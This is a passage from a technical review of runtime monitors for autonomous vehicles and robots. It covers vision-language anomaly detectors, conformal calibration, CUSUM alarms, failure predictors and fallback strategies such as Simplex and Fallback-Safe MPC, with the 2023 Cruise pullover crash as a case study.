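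That advantage depends on the stored scenes. Sinha and colleagues also computed embeddings directly from images, with a false alarm rate of 5% when the store included normal pictures from the test routes. Without pictures from those routes, the rate rose to 57%, because the monitor had the same lack of experience it was meant to detect.

### Judging a scene layer by layer

Later monitors use vision-language models, which receive the image itself. SAVANT, a method by Brusnicki and colleagues, asks a model for four separate descriptions of a picture, covering the street, the infrastructure (such as signs and signals), the movable objects and the environment (such as weather and light). A fifth query includes the picture and all four descriptions and asks for a joint verdict.

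The pictures came from CODA, a collection of 9,640 unusual scenes from real roads. A Gemini model from Google labelled them as normal or anomalous, and two people reviewed and corrected 5,078 of the labels. The test set contained 1,020 of these pictures, half of them anomalous. The table shows results for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Recall is the share of anomalies it detected, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

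| Method | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question about the picture | 62% | 79% | 73% |
| Free description, verdict from text alone | 40% | 80% | 65% |
| Free description, verdict from text and picture | 66% | 85% | 77% |
| Four layers, verdict from text alone | 92% | 71% | 77% |
| Four layers, verdict from text and picture | 90% | 82% | 85% |
| The same with automatically improved prompts | 90% | 87% | 88% |

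The four layers mainly helped the model notice anomalies, and the picture mainly reduced false alarms. But with both, Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, improved only from 55% to 59% accuracy. After training on the reviewed pictures outside the test set, it reached 93.8% accuracy and 90.8% recall with a single query.

The labels behind these figures began as a Gemini model's answers, so any mistakes the reviewers missed would favour similar models. CODA's anomalies also include fog and difficult light, so the scores do not measure only how well models recognise abnormal relations.

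### Experience from outside the driving data

The argument for such monitors is that broad pretraining gives them experience the controller lacks. A driving network may have had no training examples of a truck loaded with traffic lights, but a language model has learned from text about freight, roadworks and advertising. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model judged a video of a stop sign on a billboard above a highway. It wrote that a genuine stop sign would never hang there and that a safe driver should keep going. Many driving recordings are consistent with that reason, but none of them spells it out.

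The monitor may also have learned about these test cases, since the truck and the billboard are well-known incidents. It is no less useful for detecting similar trucks, but its success on famous examples is weaker evidence that it will recognise other strange scenes.

Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested four language models on 12 real scenes that had reportedly caused autonomous vehicles to fail. The models' stated confidence that a scene was anomalous ranged from 18% to 85% for a truck carrying traffic lights, and from 14% to 95% for stop signs printed on the back of a truck.

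One of the 12 scenes resembles the junction example. A traffic officer was directing vehicles by hand, and the autonomous car stopped because it could not interpret the gestures. Two models gave 82% and 85% for this scene, while the other two gave 5% and 10%.

Even the high figures are weak evidence. The models received text from OWL-ViT, whose vocabulary included phrases written for the 12 scenes, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". Writing such phrases in advance requires already knowing what to look for. The test also contained no normal scenes, so a program that always answered "anomaly" would have got everything right.

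### Invented hazards and lost details

Some false alarms in the driving tests of Elhafsi and colleagues concerned things that did not exist. The object detector, OWL-ViT, sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard, and the language model then reasoned correctly from that false description. When the researchers supplied exact descriptions from the simulator instead, detection rose to 100% and false alarms fell to 8%, so most of the errors came from the object detector.

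The language model made mistakes too. It once treated an ordinary building by the road as a danger because the building might block the view, and it once accepted a picture of a stop sign because autonomous cars should be able to obey stop signs. Listing the same objects in a different order was enough to reverse either verdict. The model's explanations often copied the examples in the prompt instead of analysing the scene.

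Other errors arise because a short description leaves out an important detail. The phrase "house on the sidewalk" was meant to describe a house beside the pavement, but the language model interpreted it as a house blocking the way. At the junction, "a police officer on the road" would apply whether the officer was signalling drivers to stop or beckoning them forward.

Giving the model the image, as SAVANT does, avoids this bottleneck, but the model may still answer without relying on the image. *SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) cites tests in which vision-language models answered driving questions about equally well with and without the image. The models seemed to rely largely on what is usually true on roads, which is a poor guide to an unusual scene.

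### Odd but harmless

A scene can be abnormal without requiring any reaction, which is partly why Sinha and colleagues' monitor has a second stage. In a test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast check, but the language model correctly let the drone land as planned. In written scenarios about an air taxi, GPT-4 was told to reason step by step, and it called for a safe action in 89% of dangerous abnormal scenes and 10% of harmless ones.

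Adejumo and colleagues judge the car's action instead of the scene. Their monitor receives a video that ends before the decisive moment and predicts whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. It then compares that prediction with what the car did. For example, it treats stopping for a picture of a stop sign as an anomaly, but not driving past one.

The method was right on 83.0% of 235 computer-generated clips, compared with 74.5% when the same model judged the video directly. It detected 77.3% of wrong actions, up from 53.6%, but it also raised slightly more false alarms. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from considering the action, because the two methods also differed in other ways.

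In a version of the test with hand-marked decision times, the monitor detected 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as responding to a picture of a sign, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as driving over a fire hose in use. Ignoring an officer's halt signal at a green light is also a failure to react, the type of error the monitor was worse at detecting.

### The time an answer takes

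The table shows how long different monitors took and how far a car travels in that time at 50 km/h. The researchers used different computers, so only the large differences matter.

| Monitor | Time per answer | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, fast stage | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| SAVANT, specially trained 7-billion-parameter model | 0.08 s | 1 m |
| Sinha and colleagues, slow stage with GPT-3.5 | 3.1 s | 43 m |
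| SAVANT, five queries to Gemini | 17.8 s | 247 m |
| Adejumo and colleagues | 46.9 s | 651 m |

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) proposes running a 7-billion-parameter model beside the main controller once or twice a second. Faster software cut the model's response time from about 25 seconds to half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. Runwal and colleagues consider this delay acceptable because semantic anomalies usually develop over seconds.

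The model was fast but not accurate enough. On video clips made for the British driving theory test, it detected 51 of 66 hazards but also raised 84 false alarms in 180 normal cases. Compressing the model to 4 bits per number with a common method saved another twentieth of a second but reduced the detected hazards to 7. The same compression had worked well on still pictures, so a test on those would not have revealed the problem. Runwal and colleagues conclude that the monitor must not be a car's only safety layer. Their clips show conventional developing traffic hazards, so the monitor's performance on misread signals is unknown.

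### Scenes that are new to the monitor too

Most of the tests are small. Elhafsi and colleagues' method detected 46 of 50 anomalies (92%), and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. Even that range assumes the 50 cases were independent, but many were variations on the same billboard or truck. Adejumo and colleagues used 235 clips, which came from only 15 families of scenarios. They also tried more than 30 wordings of one instruction on these clips and kept the best, which may have inflated the result.

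A more basic objection is that a monitor has gaps in its own training. Adejumo and colleagues tested this by giving their model extra training on some of the clips. Its accuracy was 93.6% on new variations of scenarios from that training, but about 73% when they withheld whole groups of scenarios, lower than the 82.1% it achieved without extra training. The extra training had taught the model particular scenarios but weakened its more general judgement.

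This result casts doubt on SAVANT's score of 93.8%. Its training and test pictures came from the same collection, so the model may have scored well partly because it was trained on the same kinds of anomalies. A stricter test would withhold from training every picture of, say, objects carried on trucks.

SENSE-VAD, a benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, covers 15 kinds of anomaly that depend on relations between people, animals and objects, such as a child running away from a parent or a dog leaving its owner. Three of these kinds appear only in the test set. For each kind, the researchers also simulated a normal counterpart in the same setting, such as the child walking calmly beside the parent. They tested 11 existing detectors, including some based on language models, and call the problem unsolved.

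A monitor can still be useful if its gaps in knowledge differ from the controller's, for instance because it has learned the traffic code. It is less useful if engineers build both from the same pretrained model, because the two systems may then misread a scene in the same way.

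## Turning a score into an alarm

A runtime monitor, the component that watches a network in operation, has to turn its scores into a decision on whether to trust the controller. The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever the current image's score exceeds a threshold. Suppose 1% of ordinary images exceed it. A car camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so there would be about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. If the car also met one officer signalling halt at a green light each hour, and the monitor raised a single alarm in response, about one alarm in 360 would be genuine.

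A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more real problems. At ten images per second, a limit of one false alarm in ten hours means that only 1 ordinary image in 360,000 may exceed the threshold. Engineers would need several times that many images to check the false alarm rate. Most monitors therefore combine the scores of several images, since real problems usually last longer than a tenth of a second.

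### Adding up evidence over time

One option is to raise the alarm only after three high scores in a row. If high scores on ordinary images were independent of each other, three in a row would have a probability of one in a million and occur about once every 28 hours. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so low sun that raises the score of one will probably raise the score of the next, and the real rate of false alarms would be much higher.

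Another option is a sliding window, which adds up only the most recent scores. Römer and colleagues compared windows with two alternatives in their robot experiments. Deciding from a single step caused false alarms in most successful runs. Adding up all the scores since the start improved accuracy, but the warnings came very late. Failed runs tend to last longer than successful ones, so their totals end up higher even if no single step looks unusual.

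The CUSUM rule (short for "cumulative sum") has no fixed window. It keeps a running total S:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + score − drift).

The drift is a constant somewhat above the usual score. Ordinary images therefore lower the total S, but never below zero, and unusual ones increase it. In the following run, the drift is 0.5 and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds 1.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
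|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| S | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The effect of the single high score at image 2 fades without causing an alarm, while the four high scores from image 5 onwards cause one at image 8. The delay from image 5 is 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres.

CUSUM needs scores on a meaningful scale, and conformal martingales are one way to get them. The monitor first computes a p-value for each input, which is the share of stored ordinary examples that look at least as unusual. For ordinary inputs, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor then bets against this, starting with a capital of 1 and multiplying it at each step by

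ε × p^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1.

With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5 and a p-value of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. The factor averages exactly 1 over evenly spread p-values, so the bet is fair. The capital in a fair game is called a martingale. Four p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the capital from 1 to 625. If the p-values are independent, the probability that ordinary inputs raise the capital to 100 is at most 1%, however long the drive.

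However, a long ordinary drive usually shrinks the capital almost to nothing, and the capital then takes a long time to recover when something strange appears. CUSUM avoids this because its total cannot fall below zero. Cai and Koutsoukos combined the two in 2020, using martingale values as the scores in the CUSUM rule. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) cites Cai and Koutsoukos's detector as one that recognised abnormal rain in simulated driving. The floor at zero also means that a long enough ordinary drive will produce a false alarm, and the threshold determines how often this happens.

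### Setting the threshold with successful runs

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a known false-alarm rate for a whole run instead of a single image. The engineer records n successful runs that played no part in training the monitor and notes the highest score in each. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score with rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counting from the smallest and rounding up. With 99 runs and a target of 5%, this is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

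If a new successful run resembles the calibration runs, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 runs are sorted by score. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5%. This guarantee does not depend on how the score works or how its values are distributed.

A single threshold of this kind needs at least 19 calibration runs to guarantee a 5% rate. Römer and colleagues recorded ten for each real robot task, and with ten runs the lowest rate it can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%. The guaranteed 5% is also an average over all the sets of calibration runs an engineer might have recorded. For one particular set of 99 runs, the true rate will usually be between 2% and 10%.

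The argument does not involve failures. A monitor that raised an alarm in a random 5% of runs, whatever the robot did, would meet the same guarantee and catch 5% of failures. Conformal calibration therefore does not show that a monitor will raise an alarm when an officer signals halt at a green light. If the score stays low there, as most scores in Case A would, the car drives on without an alarm.

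The false-alarm guarantee also fails when new runs differ from the calibration runs. Suppose an engineer calibrates a car's monitor in summer, and the car then drives safely through snow. Every score may be higher than in summer, and the monitor may raise an alarm on most trips.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that engineers can measure false alarms with ordinary data, but can measure missed detections only for situations someone has foreseen, because nobody has a representative collection of everything outside a system's intended use. For example, if half of all cases outside the intended use consist of a car leaving Germany, and a position check detects 99% of those, the system detects at least 49.5% of all such cases. A similar check could cover a junction with an officer, but only if someone had thought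 of that situation beforehand.

### Monitors that learn only from success

Several recent monitors for robot arms apply these methods without needing examples of failure. Collecting such examples is expensive and can damage the robot.

Agia describes Sentinel, a system that detects two kinds of failure. One part detects erratic behaviour by sampling many plans each time the robot replans and measuring how much consecutive plans differ where they overlap. They overlap because the robot makes a new plan before it has finished the last. The other part uses a vision-language model to detect when a robot moves smoothly but makes no progress. Both parts detect failures from the robot's behaviour, so the warning may come after the mistake has begun.

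In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared Sentinel's consistency check with their own monitor, FAIL-Detect. With 256 sampled plans, the check took 1.45 seconds per step, while FAIL-Detect's main score took at most 0.04 seconds. In nearly all the simulated settings, the check's warnings came, on average, after a successful run would have finished. The comparison left out Sentinel's vision-language model, so it does not show how well Sentinel performs as a whole.

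FAIL-Detect can use various scores. The most reliable was based on a density model of what the robot observes in successful runs. The alarm threshold changes over time, because a score that is normal while the robot grasps an object may be alarming while the arm is still moving towards it. Xu and colleagues set the threshold at each moment by adding a margin to the average score of successful runs, with a guarantee that covers the whole run.

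The best score in each setting averaged about 76% accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy to expect in practice, because an engineer would have to choose a score before knowing which one works best.

Tests on the real robots also showed that the false-alarm guarantee can fail in new conditions. In one test, the robot had to fold a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. In another, it had to wipe up a spill with a green towel after training with white and grey ones. With thresholds set from ordinary runs, most scores flagged too many successful runs, and some flagged nearly all of them. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but setting them requires experience of those conditions. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the flagged successes deserved an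 alarm because the robot was slow or jerky.

FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, tries to separate harmless novelty from failure by raising an alarm only when two warnings occur together. The first uses random network distillation to detect unfamiliar observations, and the second is based on the scatter of the robot's planned movements. A new scene that the robot can handle should trigger only the first warning, and a moment of hesitation in a familiar scene should trigger only the second, so neither should raise an alarm.

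The combination was 78% accurate, better than either score alone, and its first warning in failed runs came after 30% of the maximum run length on average. Accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair. The type of threshold made a large difference:

| Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Time of first warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, with guarantee | 59% | 13% | 45% |
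| Average plus margin, with guarantee | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Separate threshold for each moment, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The best-known result is in the last row. When each moment's threshold is set separately, a run has many chances to exceed one of them, as with the car and its ten images a second. The researchers aimed for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, so even the versions with a guarantee exceeded their targets. This does not contradict the theorem, because the tests included successful runs under changed conditions.

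With the same thresholds as in the last row, raising an alarm after either warning caught every failure but also flagged 95% of the successful runs. Requiring both warnings, however, could fail in Case A, where the driving network's plans would probably all cross the junction at normal speed. Their scatter would be low, so FIPER would raise no alarm even if it detected that the scene was new.

### Monitors that learn from failure

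*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor trained on both successful and failed runs. It was designed for vision-language-action models, which may receive new instructions every day. Robots using these models are meant to handle unfamiliar tasks, so a monitor should not treat every such task as a failure. The monitor uses the robot controller's internal features. When a run was failing, these features tended to enter the same region, even across different tasks, and a small network learned to recognise that region.

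On simulated tasks it had not been trained on, the better version had an AUROC of 78.0% for telling failed runs from successful ones. The best existing method, which reached 73.9%, compared features with stored examples of success and failure, so it also depended on failed runs. For the real-robot tests, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, 780 in total.

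Those figures use the highest score in a complete run, so late warnings count too. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well monitors separated failures from successes after a quarter of the allotted time. On unfamiliar tasks, the better version of SAFE averaged 64.8% and the paper's own monitor averaged 73.8%.

ActProbe uses only the planned movements. It measures how far each plan departs from the previous one and how large the movements are, on the theory that a robot in trouble keeps changing its plan or makes oversized corrections. Like SAFE, it learns from labelled successes and failures. Because it does not use the controller's internal features, it can also monitor robots with closed software.

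ActProbe did much worse when Huang and colleagues moved it from simulation to a real humanoid robot without further training. It was right in 6 of 12 attempts to pick up a pear and 5 of 12 to pick up a milk carton. SAFE was right in 2 and 3, and a simplified version of Sentinel's consistency check was right in 0 and 1. ActProbe did better than the other monitors but was only about as accurate as a coin toss, so it was not useful there.

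*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) addresses such shifts by giving SAFE more varied experience. The researchers added distracting objects to scenes and reworded instructions, ran the robot under these conditions, and used the new runs for both training and calibration. Detection improved in simulation and on a real robot. In simulation, a set of runs that included both visual and language changes worked better than a set with just one kind. Each run had only one kind of change, however, so the result shows that variety helps but does not test whether the monitor needs examples of both changes together.

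Rajaprakash and colleagues report SAFECAST's real-robot results as F1 scores, which combine the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. For one controller, SAFECAST raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54, but a monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, because most runs failed. For a second controller, SAFECAST scored 0.81, and constant alarms would have scored 0.77. SAFECAST's scores are averages over many thresholds, including poor ones, so a carefully chosen threshold might do better. The researchers also note that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary new conditions.

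### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs

These monitors reflect a disagreement about what an alarm should mean. Guérin and colleagues argue that the purpose of a monitor is to catch errors, and that unfamiliarity is only a stand-in for them. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs that it handles correctly:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) the right one. A good monitor should reject everything outside this set. The set depends on the network, so two networks trained on the same data may need different alarms for the same picture.

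To test the stand-in, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which was easy because they knew which images came from the ordinary test data and which they had added or altered. They used 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two networks, giving 54 cases. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new classes of object, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. The detector did worse on altered images, where it also rejected many correct answers. For example, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% when they brightened the images. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard four correct answers for each error it caught.

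The six real monitors also ranked differently when judged by the errors they caught rather than the unfamiliar images they detected, so the best at one was not necessarily the best at the other. Guérin and colleagues mainly propose judging the same monitors by the errors they catch. They do not ask engineers to abandon existing scores or to train monitors on failures. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) takes up this view for aircraft that land by camera, and calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for errors.

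*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) suggests a related check, which discards a prediction if the features inside the network that normally support it are absent. This could catch a confident answer based on the wrong part of an image. It would not help in Case A, because the feature that supports "go" is the green light, and the light really is green.

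*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) accepts the goal of detecting unfamiliar inputs but rejects the usual methods. A network trained to tell cats from dogs doesn't have to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane. Its confidence shows only how much higher it scores one label than the other, and distance between features shows only whether an input looks unusual in terms of the features the network has learned.

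In one test, a network was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance. In a larger test with 14 networks, the thresholds were set to accept 95% of ordinary images. Scores based on the networks' outputs then accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average.

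Li and colleagues extend the criticism to ensembles and other measures of epistemic uncertainty. They argue that this uncertainty disappears with unlimited ordinary data, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Their argument depends on ordinary data eventually determining every parameter in the network. In the junction example, the data don't determine how the green light and the halt signal interact, because that interaction has no effect on any training scene. An ideal measure of epistemic uncertainty would stay high for that combination even after a million more hours of the same recordings, although a real ensemble may fail to detect the uncertainty.

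### Predicting a breach of the safety rule

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring whether the whole system is about to become unsafe, rather than monitoring unfamiliarity or the network's errors. They illustrate the difference with a simulated cart that balances a pole. When they changed gravity or the pole's length or mass, the cart's movements often became very unlike those in training, but in many cases the pole stayed up.

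The safety rule requires the pole to stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps. The margin is the smallest value of

12 − |angle| and 2.4 − |position|

over those steps. If the pole leans by at most 9 degrees and the cart moves at most 2.1 units from the centre, the margin is 0.3. A negative margin means a breach. For cars, the monitor predicts the path ahead, computes the margin for a rule such as "do not collide", and raises an alarm if the margin could become negative.

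Predictions are also less reliable in new conditions, so the monitor adjusts its caution as it goes. If δ is the target rate of misses and δ_t the rate it currently allows for, the update is

δ_(t+1) = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the true margin fell outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, one miss lowers the allowed rate from 5% to 4.05%, which widens the next range. Each correct prediction raises it by only 0.05 percentage points. Over a long enough time, the share of misses approaches 5% whatever the inputs look like.

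Unlike ordinary conformal calibration, this guarantee covers unfamiliar conditions, but it applies only to the long-run average. With the same numbers, as many as 14.6% of the first 1,000 predictions could be misses, and the bound does not rule out a miss at a critical junction. Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has perfect information about the map, the vehicle's state and any obstacles.

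The method also depends on having the right rule. A car that drives past an officer's halt signal without hitting anything has not broken the rule "do not collide". The Waymo cars that passed school buses had no collisions either. The monitor would need a rule about officers and a reliable way to recognise their signals. An engineer who had thought of that rule could also have built it into the controller.

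### Errors without examples

OOD detection is useful because it does not require anyone to foresee the failure. An error predictor needs labelled failures to train on, and none exist for unseen combinations. To train one on the junction, somebody would have to record the driving network failing to stop at an officer's halt signal when the light is green, and the more obvious use of that recording would be to train the network itself to stop.

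SAFE's results on unfamiliar tasks show that error predictors can still generalise. SAFE learned from failures that included dropped objects, missed grasps and frozen arms, and a new task can go wrong in similar ways. But a car that crosses the junction smoothly at the wrong moment may move exactly as it would in a successful run until cross traffic arrives.

Li and colleagues make a similar point about training a network with an extra class for "anything else". This works only if the examples in that class resemble the inputs the network later receives, and they cite autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar inputs differ each time. The same objection applies to examples of failure.

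A monitor trained on known errors therefore cannot simply replace existing OOD scores. This does not make those scores reliable, and there is little evidence that they recognise unseen combinations. Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend including unfamiliar inputs when testing how well a monitor catches errors.

Römer and colleagues came close to such a test by dividing robot runs into four groups, according to whether the conditions had changed and whether the robot succeeded. A useful score should be higher for failures in familiar conditions than for successes in changed ones. Both of FIPER's scores met this standard on average, but many of the changes introduced new values instead of recombining familiar ones.

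The equivalent test at the junction needs two scenes that are missing from the training data. Both have a green light, but in one an officer beckons and in the other the officer signals halt. The Case A network fails only when the officer signals halt. A perfect OOD detector would raise an alarm in both scenes, while a monitor trained on other driving errors might not raise one in either.

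## What the controller does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if it makes the car act more safely than it otherwise would. The same alarm may occur when an officer signals the car to halt at a green light, where stopping is right, and when the officer beckons it forward, where stopping only holds up traffic. The response therefore has to balance the risk of a failure against the disruption caused by a needless interruption.

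### Weighing a failure against an interruption

The usual decision rule is to intervene if

probability of failure × cost of failure > cost of intervening.

Suppose the probability of failure is 2%, a failure causes a loss of 1,000 and an intervention causes a loss of 10, measured in the same unit. Carrying on has an expected loss of 20, which is more than 10, so the car should intervene. With these losses, the break-even probability is 10/1,000, or 1%.

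This version of the rule assumes the intervention always works. If the fallback, the action that replaces the controller's own, has a 1.5% chance of causing an equally bad failure, its expected loss is 10 + 15 = 25. Carrying on is then the better choice, with an expected loss of 20.

The probability of failure is hardest to estimate for unseen combinations. Engineers can estimate it for a familiar scene by counting failures in similar scenes. They need about 300 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the probability is below 1%. An unseen combination has no trials, so the data are compatible with any probability.

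The network's confidence can't replace those trials. In Case A, it gives "go" a probability of 98% when an officer signals halt at a green light. If that were accurate, the chance of failure would be 2%, which happens to be enough to trigger an intervention. At 99.5%, the expected loss would appear to be only 5 and the car would continue, even though "go" is always wrong in this scene. Assuming a high probability of failure for every new combination would not work either, because the car would intervene constantly.

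### Slowing down and stopping

The cost of intervening depends on the response. The table compares five.

| Response | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Enough time and distance before the hazard | The car still takes the wrong action, only more slowly |
| Stop | A place where a stationary car is safe | The car blocks others or remains in danger |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Reliable inputs and an early enough switch | Both controllers rely on the same faulty information |
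| Ask a person | A connection, someone free to answer, and time | The answer comes late or is wrong |
| Stay out of the conditions | Advance knowledge of where they will occur | They occur somewhere unexpected |

Slowing down has little downside and gives the other responses more time. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at a deceleration of 5 m/s² a car needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 7 metres from 30 km/h. Slowing down is not enough on its own, however, because a car that crosses the junction at 30 km/h is still disobeying the officer.

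A car that stops in a traffic lane can itself be a hazard, so developers often program cars to pull over before stopping. The industry calls the stable, stopped state at the end of this manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the definition does not require the risk to be minimal.

### A pullover that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her. Koopman's timeline shows that it stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her and moved off again 0.05 seconds later to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

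Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software used the type of collision to decide whether to pull over or stay put. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, which makes sense after a minor scrape but not when a person is under the car.

The software therefore chose its fallback based on perception that had already gone wrong. It last classified the woman correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the car hit her, and the car's body then hid much of her from its laser sensors. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them. It stopped the car because a wheel was slipping. If the wheel had not slipped, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

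Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move at all. The intervention rule would easily have justified waiting for them, since a short delay does little harm compared with the possible injury.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that the updated version would have kept the car stationary in this crash. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, that would be once every 5 to 50 weeks.

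### A simpler controller in reserve

The system can also hand control to a second controller. The Simplex design, an older idea from control engineering, pairs a capable but hard-to-verify controller with a simple one whose behaviour engineers can prove safe within certain limits. A switch puts the simple controller in charge before the system leaves those limits.

Suppose the simple controller can only brake in a straight line. At speed v, with a switching delay t and a deceleration a, it needs a distance of

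vt + v²/(2a).

At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the stopping distance is about 22 metres, so the switch must act while an obstacle is still at least that far away. The switch does not need to detect why the network is failing or whether the scene is unfamiliar, so it also protects against failures from causes that nobody foresaw.

The protection covers only the dangers specified in the safety rule. As with Lin and colleagues' monitor, a rule about obstacles alone would not make the car obey the officer.

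The switch also depends on knowing how far away the obstacle is. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) makes a similar criticism of safety filters, which correct a controller's actions when those actions would take the system out of a safe set. Existing filters assume either perfect information about the system's state or an estimate of known accuracy. If the state estimate comes from a camera network in unfamiliar conditions, even a verified controller may brake too late.

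### Keeping an escape route open

Their own method, Fallback-Safe MPC, plans for the loss of that information. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first and then plans again. The system normally uses a neural network to estimate its state, such as its position. It also has a few measurements that do not depend on the network, such as speed from a wheel sensor.

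The engineers first define a recovery region, a set of states in which the system can remain safe using only those other measurements. For a drone, this might be standing on the ground away from a road. At every step, the controller then does the following:

1. It computes two plans, one for the normal task and one that leads to the recovery region without the network.
2. It allows for the largest normal estimation error and for disturbances such as wind. The second plan must work for every combination of these within set limits.
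3. It requires both plans to begin with the same action, and carries out that action.
4. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the controller follows the rest of the second plan. Otherwise it computes two new plans.

Because both plans start with the same action, the controller can take it and still follow the second plan to safety. The second plan was also made before the alarm, so it does not rely on the estimate that the monitor has just rejected.

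In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road and could lose its position estimate at any time. Landing was safe on either side but not on the road. With Fallback-Safe MPC, the drone kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only once it had a plan for landing on the far side. A controller that looked for a landing place only after the drone lost its position estimate had to land it on the road.

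The main test used an aircraft taxiing along a runway in a realistic flight simulator. A network estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. It was trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, but the test included rain, snow and darkness. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error as its score, and the fallback was to brake to a halt. The network counted as unreliable if its estimate was off by more than 7 degrees or 1.3 metres.

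Sinha and colleagues calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. Here, conformal calibration limits missed alarms instead of false ones. This requires examples of failure, so the researchers recorded the score at the first moment in each calibration run when the network became unreliable. The guarantee is

miss rate ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + D,

where δ is a chosen tolerance, n is the number of calibration runs with such a failure, and D measures how much later failures differ from those in the calibration runs, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). With δ = 4%, n = 99 and D = 0, the limit is 5%.

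The measured miss rate stayed within the limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even with a 5% limit. With a 10% limit, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where it braked, it would have left the runway without the fallback. The other stops were unnecessary. The method does not let the system resume normal operation afterwards.

D was 0 in this test because the calibration runs included the same mixture of weather as the test runs. If a new kind of failure has nothing in common with those in the calibration runs, D is 1 and the limit exceeds 100%, which guarantees nothing. The method therefore suits new conditions that engineers can sample in advance. It also assumes a good model of how the system moves, and it covers errors in the estimated state but not wrong decisions. For example, a car that correctly locates the light and the officer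 but obeys the light instead of the officer has no estimation error to detect.

The later two-stage monitor tested with a delivery drone extends this idea from one escape route to several.

### Robots that ask for help

A controller can also ask a person what to do. To be useful, it has to ask when it would otherwise make a mistake, but not so often that the person might as well do the job. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called KnowNo for robots that use a language model to plan their next step.

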